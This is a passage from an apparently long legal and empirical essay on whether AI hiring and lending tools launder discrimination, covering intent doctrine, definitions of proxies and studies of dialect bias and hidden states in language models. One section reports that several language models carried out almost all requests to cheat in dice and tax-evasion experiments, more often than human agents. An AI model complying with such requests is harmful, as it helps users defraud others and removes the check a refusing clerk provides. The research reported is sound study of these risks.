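A prompt that tells the model to "prefer men" is close to an admission of discriminatory purpose, if someone has kept it. The applicant doesn't need to show malice. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery maker that kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead to protect any children they might have. The policy was unlawful despite its protective motive because it openly classified by sex. A prompt can lawfully name a trait, for example by telling the model to ignore sex. The best defence for a manager who wrote "prefer men" would be that the model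 disregarded the instruction, but she would then have to explain to a jury why she wrote it.

"No commitments at home" might mean "no mothers", or it might be a clumsy way of asking who can work nights. An earlier draft of the prompt, a message to a colleague or the manager's own testimony could show which was meant. Fox, for instance, testified that he had identified minority projects by their focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". The model's answers are weaker evidence, because even if it rejects every mother, that shows how it responds to the phrase, which may not be what the manager meant. An applicant would have much the same difficulty proving the manager's meaning if the phrase had appeared in a keyword rule.

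The two managers who ask "Is this a good fit?" use identical prompts. One of them knows that the model rejects most women, but under *Feeney* that knowledge is not enough to prove discriminatory purpose. An applicant would also need evidence that the manager welcomed the result. The manager might have tried five prompts and kept the one that produced the fewest women, or turned down a corrected version of the model that would have cost her nothing. She might also have overruled the model's rejections of men but never its rejections of women, which would resemble what the San Francisco supervisors did. An investigation of the model alone would miss this evidence because it concerns the manager's own conduct.

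The manager who never looked at her results has no discriminatory purpose. She is also slightly safer from a claim of intentional discrimination than the manager who checked, because checking creates a document that a lawyer can use. Employers still have a reason to check because of disparate impact law.

An applicant could still argue that the model's criterion was the employer's own. If an expert proved that the model marked people down for being women, the employer was in effect applying a rule that classified by sex, and *Johnson Controls* held that a good motive does not excuse such a rule. McMahon's ruling involves a similar step, but Fox saw written reasons and adopted them. It is less clear that a manager who accepts a bare "no" from the model has adopted the criterion that produced it.

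Swisher calls the intent doctrines "essentially useless" against algorithms, while granting that the people who develop or implement one may have discriminatory intent. "Useless" is too strong for "Prefer men" and for coded prompts, where the relevant intent is the manager's, but it is about right for the manager who never checked. That manager's applicants might prove beyond doubt that the model relied on their sex and still lose, because nobody wanted it to. Premise 4 of the laundering argument, that liability often depends on showing the reliance, therefore understates the difficulty, since under a law that requires intent, an applicant who has shown reliance may still have to prove that someone intended it.

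### Vague instructions and cheating

The four managers' motives were settled before they typed anything. A vague instruction might also tempt people to seek a result they would be ashamed to request openly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with dice. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents for ten sixes. The study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

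| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. To cheat by writing a rule, people had to type "report 6" next to a roll of 2, whereas the dial let them profit without spelling out the lie. The figure of 15% needs some care because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted everything short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating.

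In a separate experiment, closer to how people use language models, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words. About 25% said they had asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. The largest effect of vagueness therefore appeared when participants set a dial, and nothing similar appeared when they wrote prompts. It is hard to know which result better fits a hiring prompt. A prompt like "Is this a good fit?" is written in words but leaves as much unsaid as the dial, whereas people who want a particular die roll reported more or less have to say so.

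The models also complied more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully on the dice, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Across the dice task and a similar one about evading tax, human assistants carried out about 25% to 40% of such requests, although they lost money by refusing. All four models are old now, but the difference still matters for discrimination because a clerk whose boss tells him to throw out the mothers' applications may refuse, and may testify later.

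In a supplementary study, participants picked an assistant after seeing how each had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest assistants and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Their choice most closely resembles that of a manager who tries several prompts and keeps the one whose results she likes.

Even so, the dice experiments are only indirect evidence about discrimination. Participants knew the true number, knew that reporting a different one was a lie, and earned money by lying. A manager who rejects mothers has no true number to misreport and usually earns nothing from each rejection. She may not think she is doing anything wrong, or even notice that she has a preference, in which case she would feel no guilt that a vague prompt could relieve. The experiments also measured how people behave when they can deny to themselves what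 they are doing, which is different from what a court can prove against them.

### The cat's paw rule

In larger organisations, the person who makes a decision often relies on what others report. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and both of his supervisors resented his military duties. One of them, Janice Mulally, asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". Mulally gave Staub a written warning under a rule that he said did not exist. The other supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, later reported him for violating the warning. Staub did not accuse Linda Buck, the head of human resources, of hostility to reservists. She relied on Korenchuk's report, read Staub's file and fired him.

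In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the hospital's argument that it was liable only if the person who made the decision had a bad motive. An employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to a protected status, intends the act to lead to a firing or similar harm, and causes that harm directly enough. Lawyers call this the cat's paw rule, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. Staub sued under a law that protects people in military service, but SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* notes that it is worded much like other discrimination laws. The official who fired Staub had reviewed his file, but that did not automatically protect the hospital. An employer avoids liability through its own investigation only if the investigation leads it to fire the employee for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased report.

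A model's recommendation can cause a rejection just as directly as Korenchuk's report caused Staub's firing. But a model has no hostility to women and no plan to keep one out of a job, at least in any sense the rule recognises. The Court rejected Staub's broader theory that it was enough for prejudice to have put a bad entry in his file. It reasoned that when an unbiased person relies on a report that prejudice produced, prejudice may be a factor in the decision, but it is "a considerable stretch" to call it a motivating one. A manager who trusts a skewed model is in a similar position to that person.

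Tracing the skew back to people doesn't establish discriminatory purpose either. A model may have learned from the choices of prejudiced recruiters, much as Franglen's program at St George's copied the admissions staff. Those recruiters may have been hostile to women, but they did not intend the rejection of an applicant they had never heard of. *Staub* requires that the person intended the consequence of the biased act, not just that it was foreseeable.

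The rule in *Staub* should work better against someone who uses a model as a tool. Suppose a regional manager wants no mothers on the night shift and adds a line about "gaps in availability" to the prompt every warehouse uses. A local manager follows the recommendations in good faith. The regional manager acted out of hostility and meant the line to produce rejections, and the local manager's use of her own judgment does not break the chain of causation. A footnote in *Staub* defines intent to include believing that a result is substantially certain, so the regional manager need not have had a particular applicant in mind. The applicant would still have to prove the hostility, and would have a harder case if the line came from an employee of the software supplier. The Court left open whether an employer is liable even for a biased co-worker who is not a supervisor.

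Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result in *Staub* for a different reason. He wrote that a motive has to be in the mind of whoever makes the decision, but that an official who merely rubber-stamps a recommendation has handed the decision to the person who recommended it. By this reasoning, a manager who approves everything a model suggests would have handed the decisions to the model, and there would be no mind in which to look for a motive.

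The best argument for extending the rule is the Court's worry about evasion. Under the hospital's theory, an employer could have shielded itself from liability by letting an isolated official decide whom to fire, as long as the official looked at the file first. Employers can now get similar protection by having a model evaluate applicants. But the Court was worried about recommendations that somebody "designed and intended" to cause harm. A judge who dropped that requirement would make employers liable for results without intent, and that kind of liability belongs under disparate impact law.

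### A person who checks the recommendations

Employers often answer concerns about biased models by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 575 people online to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and 528 provided usable data. For each shortlist, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four had similar qualifications, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves to control the bias.

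Without recommendations, participants favoured white candidates for the high-status jobs 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the supposed AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the researchers used milder biases, based on those they had measured in real models, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. Even people who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

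The experiment probably exaggerates how readily an experienced recruiter would follow the model's advice. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing someone worse. A reviewer might resist if the model passed over someone clearly better. Each participant also saw only four shortlists, too few to notice a pattern that might be obvious after two hundred. On the other hand, the researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and real employers cannot discard the decisions of inattentive reviewers.

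Participants who took a test of unconscious bias beforehand were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Human review may do more to protect the employer from claims of intentional discrimination than to protect the applicant. Participants chose evenly without a model's recommendations, so most of them could probably have sworn truthfully that they had nothing against any group. Like Buck, such a reviewer relies on a biased recommendation without sharing the bias. But Buck relied on two supervisors who had a motive, whereas the reviewer may be relying only on a model.

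Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that users should not bear all the responsibility. The scientists who build these systems know the risks, she says, and need to reduce the bias. That may be fair ethically, but it does little to help an applicant prove intent. A developer who sells a model knowing that it is skewed acts in spite of the harm, which is not a discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*.

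## What makes a feature a proxy for a protected trait

The word "proxy" has several meanings. Many people would say that veteran status was a proxy for sex in *Feeney*, although the Supreme Court found no intention to exclude women, but they are using the word in a sense that the Court's test does not allow. A programmer who wants to remove racial proxies from a model's inputs has to choose a definition, which Gamal (2026) calls "far from obvious" in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*.

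### Association, use and intention

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares definitions that rest on statistical association, causal effect and intention.

Under the loosest definition, a feature is a proxy if it is associated with the protected trait. Tschantz uses "capacity" to mean how accurately a feature can recreate the trait. Almost every feature has some capacity, so an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call nearly any feature a proxy. The result also depends on which population the auditor examines, because a feature might reveal race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole.

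The choice of measure also affects which features count as proxies. Suppose half of 10,000 job applicants are women, and 50 of those women attended a women's college. The correlation between sex and attendance is only about 0.07, because the other 4,950 women studied elsewhere. Yet anyone who reads the college's name knows the applicant's sex. Height correlates with sex much more strongly, but an applicant of average height could easily be a man or a woman.

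A causal definition adds that the feature must affect the decision. The statement "zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes only an association, so it doesn't establish that a particular credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. A stricter version requires that the feature be used because of its association with the protected trait. A delivery firm's software that prefers nearby postcodes only because they shorten the commute would not meet this definition, even if postcode is associated with race.

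Under a definition based on intention, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it to target the trait. The classic case is redlining, in which American lenders refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. Tschantz does not choose between the competing definitions and concludes that the term covers several related concerns.

### When the trait does the predicting

For Prince and Schwarcz, a neutral practice is proxy discrimination when it is useful at least partly because it harms a protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants. These variants predict certain cancers, and members are more likely to carry them, so membership predicts claims. If the model included genetic risk, membership would probably no longer help predict claims, so it is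 a proxy for genetic information.

Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on African Americans, because it would predict claims just as well after the statistician controlled for race.

Nobody at the insurer has to intend this discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz think it is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data contains the same information. Software without access to the trait will use data that correlates with it, and if the obvious proxies are banned, it will use less obvious ones.

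Their test is harder to apply when a feature predicts for two reasons. In an invented town, a lender has 2,000 past borrowers from two groups and two postcodes:

| Postcode | Group A | Group B | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 800 borrowers, 20% defaulted | 200 borrowers, 10% defaulted | 18% defaulted |
| West | 200 borrowers, 15% defaulted | 800 borrowers, 5% defaulted | 7% defaulted |

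A lender who sees only postcodes finds a gap of 11 percentage points. Within either group, however, the gap between East and West is only 5 points. The rest arises because group A defaults 10 points more often than group B in the same postcode and makes up 80% of borrowers in East but 20% in West:

11 = 5 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2)

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that all of a feature's predictive power come from the protected trait. On that reading, postcode is not a proxy here, because only 6 of the 11 points depend on group membership. But Prince and Schwarcz's own phrase is "at least in part", which would make postcode a proxy.

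Whether a feature is a proxy also depends on what other data the lender has. Prince and Schwarcz's definition excludes cases where permitted data captures the same information more directly. If group A defaults more often only because its members earn less, postcode could be a proxy at a bank that has no income data but not at one that asks about income.

One proposed remedy is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted features. The lender would record each borrower's group, estimate the 5-point effect of postcode, and then score everyone as if they belonged to an average mix of the two groups. It would predict that 15% of borrowers in East and 10% in West will default. These predictions would be less accurate, and the lender would have to collect data on group membership, which it is supposed to ignore.

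### Postcode, college, leave and height

Hellman also describes a historical definition, under which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination or injustice explains its link to the trait. The table applies three definitions to four features. It assumes that the decision-maker marks people down for each feature.

| Feature | Association | Prince and Schwarcz | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, in lending | Yes, in a segregated city | Yes for the part that race explains, unless other data captures it | Yes |
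| Women's college, in hiring | Yes, though it identifies few women | Only if sex predicts the result the employer wants, such as ratings from managers who mark women down | Probably, since many such colleges arose because others excluded women |
| Parental leave, in promotion | Yes, where mothers take more of it | No, if leave predicts the same for mothers and fathers | Arguable |
| Minimum height, in hiring | Yes, strongly | No if the job needs reach; partly yes if height stands in for strength | No |

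Height can stand in for sex when an employer uses it to guess strength, because men are on average both taller and stronger. But if the job is to reach a high shelf, height itself matters, and short men do as badly as short women. Neither case involves a proxy under the historical definition, although a height rule may keep out more women than a rule based on any of the other three features.

Under the intention standard, each of the four features is a proxy only if someone chose it to exclude the group. Hellman notes that this would leave almost no proxies in machine learning, and the warehouse manager who never checked her results would not be using any.

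### Whether proxies are a moral problem of their own

Hellman doubts that examples can settle which definition is right, because each definition matches a way people use the word. She thinks that when people ask whether the Facebook group is a proxy, they are asking whether to treat a rule about the group as if it were a rule about genes. In this sense, calling a feature a proxy means that using it needs as strong a justification as using the trait itself, which some uses will have.

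On this view, the answer to the proxy problem depends on two older disputes rather than on a separate moral question. One dispute is about what discrimination is. Hellman describes Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified. If discrimination means acting for a certain reason, Jack did not discriminate by race, and software could rarely do so because it has no reasons. If it is enough that race caused the decision, both Jack and software could discriminate by race.

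The other dispute is about why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman's answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, so a feature is a proxy if acting on it expresses much the same thing. She thinks rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, does this. She considers postcode a closer case and decides it by the well-known racial history of lending by neighbourhood. Parental leave, unlike height, would presumably resemble the Wellesley case, because many people would see a penalty for taking it as a penalty on mothers.

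This account doesn't fit a hidden criterion well. If a model marks down every Wellesley graduate and nobody notices, it is unclear what the rejections express or to whom. Hellman could reply that people can be demeaned without knowing it, but then courts would find the test hard to apply.

### Inseparable proxies in UK and EU law

UK and EU law divide discrimination into direct and indirect, roughly matching disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. An employer generally cannot defend direct discrimination this way, except when it is based on age.

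Courts in the UK and EU can find direct discrimination without a bad motive if the criterion is inseparable from the trait. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James, aged 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason.

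*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, applies this idea to software. Most lawyers treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. The paper argues that some of it may be direct, which would remove the proportionality defence, according to the summary on UT Austin School of Information's *Reuben Binns* page. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), by Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, proposes testing for such discrimination by checking whether a feature can recreate the trait and whether the system uses it.

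A rule against graduates of a women's college is a strong candidate for direct discrimination because, like a rule against pregnancy, it harms almost nobody but women. A penalty for paternity leave would be similar for men. Parental leave, postcode and height are all separable from protected traits, so rules about them would normally be indirect discrimination. It is hard to say how closely a feature must match a trait for a rule about it to count as direct discrimination. If the threshold were 95%, an employer could try to justify a rule about a feature with a 90% match but would have no such defence at 95%.

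US law has a weaker counterpart. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) cites a 1993 Supreme Court opinion: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." The Court meant that a judge can readily presume intent to discriminate from such a close match, but the legal test is still intent.

### Three legal tests of proxy power

Fagan proposes that courts measure a model's proxy power, which is how much a protected trait indirectly explains the outcome through the model's other features. He considers three rules.

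Almost everything a university or bank wants to know correlates with race, including exam results, income and debt. This is the objection to the simplest rule, a ban on all proxies. Fagan sees a case for a ban only when a feature matches the trait almost perfectly and other data would work equally well. Suppose high schools are so segregated that the school's name reveals race for 20% of applicants. A university that knows this, and uses the name although grades would work equally well, will have trouble persuading a judge that it did not intend to select by race.

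Under the comparative minimum, an organisation must choose the model with the least proxy power from those that are equally accurate. Fagan imagines an employer hiring 100 people. A model that considers their undergraduate subject picks 60 men and 40 women, and without the subject it picks 50 of each. If the projected profit is $20 million either way, the employer has to drop the subject. But the rule works only when the goal is measurable, and models that answer "Is this a good fit?" can't be compared for accuracy. Fagan proposes that the applicant can guess the employer's goals, and a judge who finds the guess reasonable can make the employer state them. A change that helps women may also hurt Native Americans, so Fagan suggests minimising average proxy power, which could still leave one group worse off.

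A cap on proxy power would permit any model that stays below a limit, such as 5%. Courts would no longer have to compare models that differ by less than the error in measuring them. However, a badly chosen limit would either permit real discrimination or forbid useful models. Fagan expects caps to work best in stable fields such as lending.

The cap also needs a sound measure of proxy power, and the one Fagan uses as an illustration is flawed. He takes the share of variation in loan repayment that a model explains, adds race to the model, and counts the increase as proxy power. If the share goes from 65% to 70%, the proxy power is 5%. But the increase measures what race adds to the features already in the model. In a completely segregated town, postcode and race carry the same information, so adding race to a model that includes postcode would not increase the share, and a perfect proxy would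 score zero. It would be better to measure how much postcode's effect shrinks when race is added. In the invented town, it shrank from 11 points to 5. Fagan also describes a measure that combines each feature's correlation with race and its importance to the prediction. This avoids the flaw, though he warns of other errors.

Swisher proposes a threshold based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps predict another. If a model's decisions predicted people's race or sex too well, the law would presume discrimination. Nobody would have to find the responsible feature, which is an advantage with a language model because it has no list of features to inspect. But mutual information is an average. If a model rejected all 50 graduates of women's colleges among 10,000 applicants and treated everyone else alike, its decisions would barely help predict applicants' sex overall.

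### The same objection from both sides

Opponents and supporters of affirmative action sometimes object to the same proxies. Swisher cites a 2025 lawsuit against Sirius XM alleging that hiring software excluded African Americans by using zip codes, schools and job histories. Culver (2025), in *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, complains that schools and government bodies use zip codes and income to continue racial preferences, which the Supreme Court barred in university admissions in 2023.

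The US Justice Department took up the second complaint in guidance for recipients of federal funding, issued on 29 July 2025. According to Hellman, the guidance gives "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples of neutral criteria that can work as proxies. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the guidance treats race-neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation adopts them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Issues Memorandum for Federal Funding Recipients Addressing Unlawful Discrimination Practices* (2025) notes that the guidance offers "non-binding suggestions".

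The guidance defines proxies by intention, which determines who is at fault. A university that favours certain postcodes in order to admit more Black students is using a proxy, but a bank whose software starts using postcode without anyone intending it is not, even if the bank turns away more people. A definition based on association and use would count both as using proxies. Under Hellman's definition, a university would probably be excused for favouring students whose parents had no degree, even if its purpose was racial diversity, because the preference demeans nobody. She adds that in US law *Feeney* makes intention necessary, but the courts have not settled whether it is enough when the aim is to increase diversity.

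### Reliance on fields that predict nothing

Prince and Schwarcz describe software that learned from outcomes and so uses a feature because it predicts something. A language model asked for a judgment usually has not learned from the user's own outcomes and may give weight to a feature that predicts nothing. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested this with simulated patients in August 2026.

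Each prompt described two patients by numbers with clinical names, and the model chose which patient to prioritise. The main version used twelve numbers, eight of which always carried information about how ill the patient was. The other four were proxies, whose values shifted with membership of a group that the prompt never mentioned. Wu and Xiao controlled how much the proxies added to a patient's true risk, and could set this to zero. The model also saw 80 example patients with their risk scores.

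They then took one patient from each of 99 pairs and replaced only the proxy numbers with those the same patient would have had in the other group. They measured reliance as the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose that patient. For comparison, they fitted Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, to the same 80 examples and tested it with the same swaps. This reference learner shows how much reliance the examples justified.

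When the proxies predicted nothing, the learner's average reliance on the numbers was zero. All four language models relied on them heavily. Wu and Xiao also showed the same proxies as four ordered levels, and then as arbitrary two-letter codes:

| Model | Reliance on numbers | On "level 1" to "level 4" | On arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
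| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Every model relied more on the levels than on the codes, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. This seems to be partly because the models treated a higher level as a greater need. Credit tiers, income bands and deprivation scores are ordered in the same way and often correlate with group membership.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly predictive, until they accounted for about a third of the variation in true risk. The learner's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, while the language models' reliance barely changed. For each point of increase in the learner's reliance, that of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by 0.05 of a point on average. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by 0.28 in a repeated measurement.

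As a result, the same audit finding can reflect either excessive or appropriate reliance. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies had no predictive value, and 21 points when the learner's reliance was 23. The first figure is almost all excess and the second is about right, but an auditor who only swapped the proxies and counted changed decisions would see nearly the same result in both cases. Reliance can also be too low. When Wu and Xiao gave predictive proxies social names, such as neighbourhood and occupation terms, and showed no examples, Sonnet relied on them about 10 to 12 points less than the true scoring rule did. Accuracy doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate either, because in one setting the models' reliance differed by almost 17 points while their accuracy differed by about two.

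Sonnet was the only model Wu and Xiao tested on real hospital records. When they replaced a patient's insurer and admission source with values drawn from the pattern for the other race (Black or white), its choices changed by only 0.2 points on average. But when they changed the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, its choices shifted by 40 points under a scoring rule that justified a shift of about 10. The experiments did not include human decision-makers, who may also read too much into a rising scale.

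Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires a proxy's usefulness to derive from its association with a protected group, so it excludes features that predict nothing. A language model that uses such features as proxies still favours one group, which is a good reason to define proxies by association and use when a language model makes the decision. Matching the reference learner also would not make a decision lawful. For example, a bank may not use race in lending decisions, even if it helps to predict who defaults.

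### Finding a proxy and weakening it

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, offers lenders a way to measure proxy capacity that takes account of cases like the women's college. The November 2026 method divides a feature into slices, finds the slice with the highest share of group members, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is how many times as likely members are as other people to fall in the slice. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, setting B at 19 gives a threshold of about 83%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be unfair to small groups, because members would have to be 19 times as likely as others to fall in the slice if the group were half the population, but 614 times as likely if it were 3%.

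In simulated data, 91% of people in one slice of a feature belonged to the protected group, although the feature's overall correlation with membership was 0.02. Mutual information was poor at detecting rare values that indicated membership. A rare value with 92% group members scored 0.014, while a feature with a similar peak share of members but a link to the group across its whole range scored 0.315. A single legal threshold for a feature's mutual information would probably miss the rare value.

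Lenders usually delete a flagged feature. Sharma proposes adjusting it instead. For example, a lender could trim very long credit histories so that they no longer reveal age. The method trains a program to calculate a correction for each person from their other features, and aims to keep both proxy capacity and the corrections small. In simulations, it cut proxy capacity by 35% to 72%. Where the flagged feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

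The user chooses B, and that choice strongly affects which features are flagged. With B set at 3, Sharma flagged low schooling as a proxy for "some other race" in Californian census data. That group made up about 12% of the population and at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. With B set at 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and the feature would have passed easily. Sharma suggests using features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points for choosing B, which risks building current practice into the test. The lending company Upstart employs Sharma, funded the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

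The test also checks one feature at a time, so it can miss features that look harmless individually but reveal a trait together. This is a serious limit for language models, because a résumé combines many small signals. Sharma sketches an untested alternative for such combinations, in which a separate program estimates the writer's group from the whole text and rewrites whatever reveals too much, for instance by changing dialect into standard English. An employer using this method would have to guess every applicant's race or sex before the model read the text.

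## Inferred traits and reasons the model does not state

A language model that reads a résumé may infer the applicant's race or sex from small clues in the text without being asked. Premise 2 of the laundering argument is that a model can use a protected trait it has inferred and show no visible sign of doing so. For this to happen, the text must contain information about the trait, the model must detect that information, and the information must change the model's answer. Researchers have tested each step, but seldom all three in one experiment.

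Inferring a trait from indirect evidence is the least doubtful step in discrimination by proxy. A résumé may name a mosque or a women's college, and even if an applicant leaves those out, their use of language can suggest their background. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an experiment published in 1999 in which one person phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the caller got substantially fewer appointments when speaking African American or Chicano English than when speaking standard American English.

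### Judging writers by their dialect

Psychologists study attitudes to dialect by playing recordings of the same words in different dialects and asking listeners what the speakers are like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes a written version of this test for language models. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to various adjectives. None of the prompts mentioned race.

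GPT-4, the newest of the 12 models, linked the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". For prompts that explicitly mentioned African Americans, its top five traits were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". An auditor who only used prompts that mentioned Black people explicitly would have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

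Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When a tweet was the only evidence in a trial, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. Real courts consider more evidence than a single tweet, and more evidence would probably have reduced the effect of dialect.

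Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' adjectives rose from −0.2 to 1.0 when African Americans were named, but only from −1.1 to −1.0 for the dialect, a change that could be due to chance. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training can make a model's descriptions of a group more favourable while barely changing what it associates with the group's dialect.

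These models are all old now, but the pattern persists. Abdullah and Orji ran a similar test on ten open-weight models, using adjectives that matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated more negative adjectives with African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than with standard American English. The test measured word probabilities, so it doesn't show how many tenants would lose a flat.

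An employer might reply that the model was marking down poor English, which is a fair criterion for some jobs. Abdullah and Orji can partly test this explanation because Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English are both Nigerian, but only the standard has prestige. The models favored Nigerian Standard English over the American standard when judging tenants, which suggests that prestige matters. But they came to disfavor Nigerian Standard English as the relationship became more personal, which prestige alone does not explain. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which weakens the test, although two native speakers checked them.

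Testing models on one text at a time may also hide part of the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) found a larger bias when models compared a tweet in each dialect than when they judged one tweet at a time. Further training reduced the average gap for some traits when the model judged single tweets, but the gains did not consistently hold in comparisons. When an employer uses a model to rank applicants, the task is closer to comparing tweets than to judging them one at a time.

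### The same question from different people

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used more natural material than job applications written like tweets. It drew on a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The participants had recorded their age, sex, ethnicity and other details. Kearney and colleagues put each conversation before the same questions, as if the user had gone on to ask them. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answer to each was yes, no or a number, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

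In tests of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), the answers to more than half of the questions in some subject areas differed detectably between Black and white users, or between women and men. Chance alone would produce a difference on about 5% of questions. Both models suggested lower starting salaries to users who were not white and to older users, and both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit. But Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women, and both models were generally more likely to tell users who were not white to see a doctor.

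The result is less serious than "more than half" makes it sound. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference is detectable, and the largest average salary gap was just over $400. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues also selected the ones on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect.

The cause is also unclear. Some users may have stated their ethnicity or sex, and groups may have chosen different topics. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the data can't easily separate race from region. The title attributes the differences to "the way you talk", which the design can't establish. The experiment does show that a chatbot with a record of earlier conversation can give different groups different answers to an identical question. A model could do that by reacting to a topic, without forming anything like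 a guess about the user's race. The topic would then be a proxy under the previous section's definition based on association and use.

### Equal approvals and unequal hidden states

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn whether it has inferred a trait. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which the next layer takes as input. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) examined a model's hidden states while it judged mortgage applications.

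One test used 1,500 pairs of applications with the same credit score, income, loan and county. One application in each pair had a name more common among Black Americans and the other a name more common among white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.1% of the first group and 27.3% of the second. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. An auditor who looked only at the decisions would have passed the model.

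Tripathy and Buckmann then took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They subtracted the state for the white name from the state for the Black name in every pair and averaged the results. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To see whether it could affect a decision, they multiplied it and added it back:

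new hidden state = old hidden state + α × average difference

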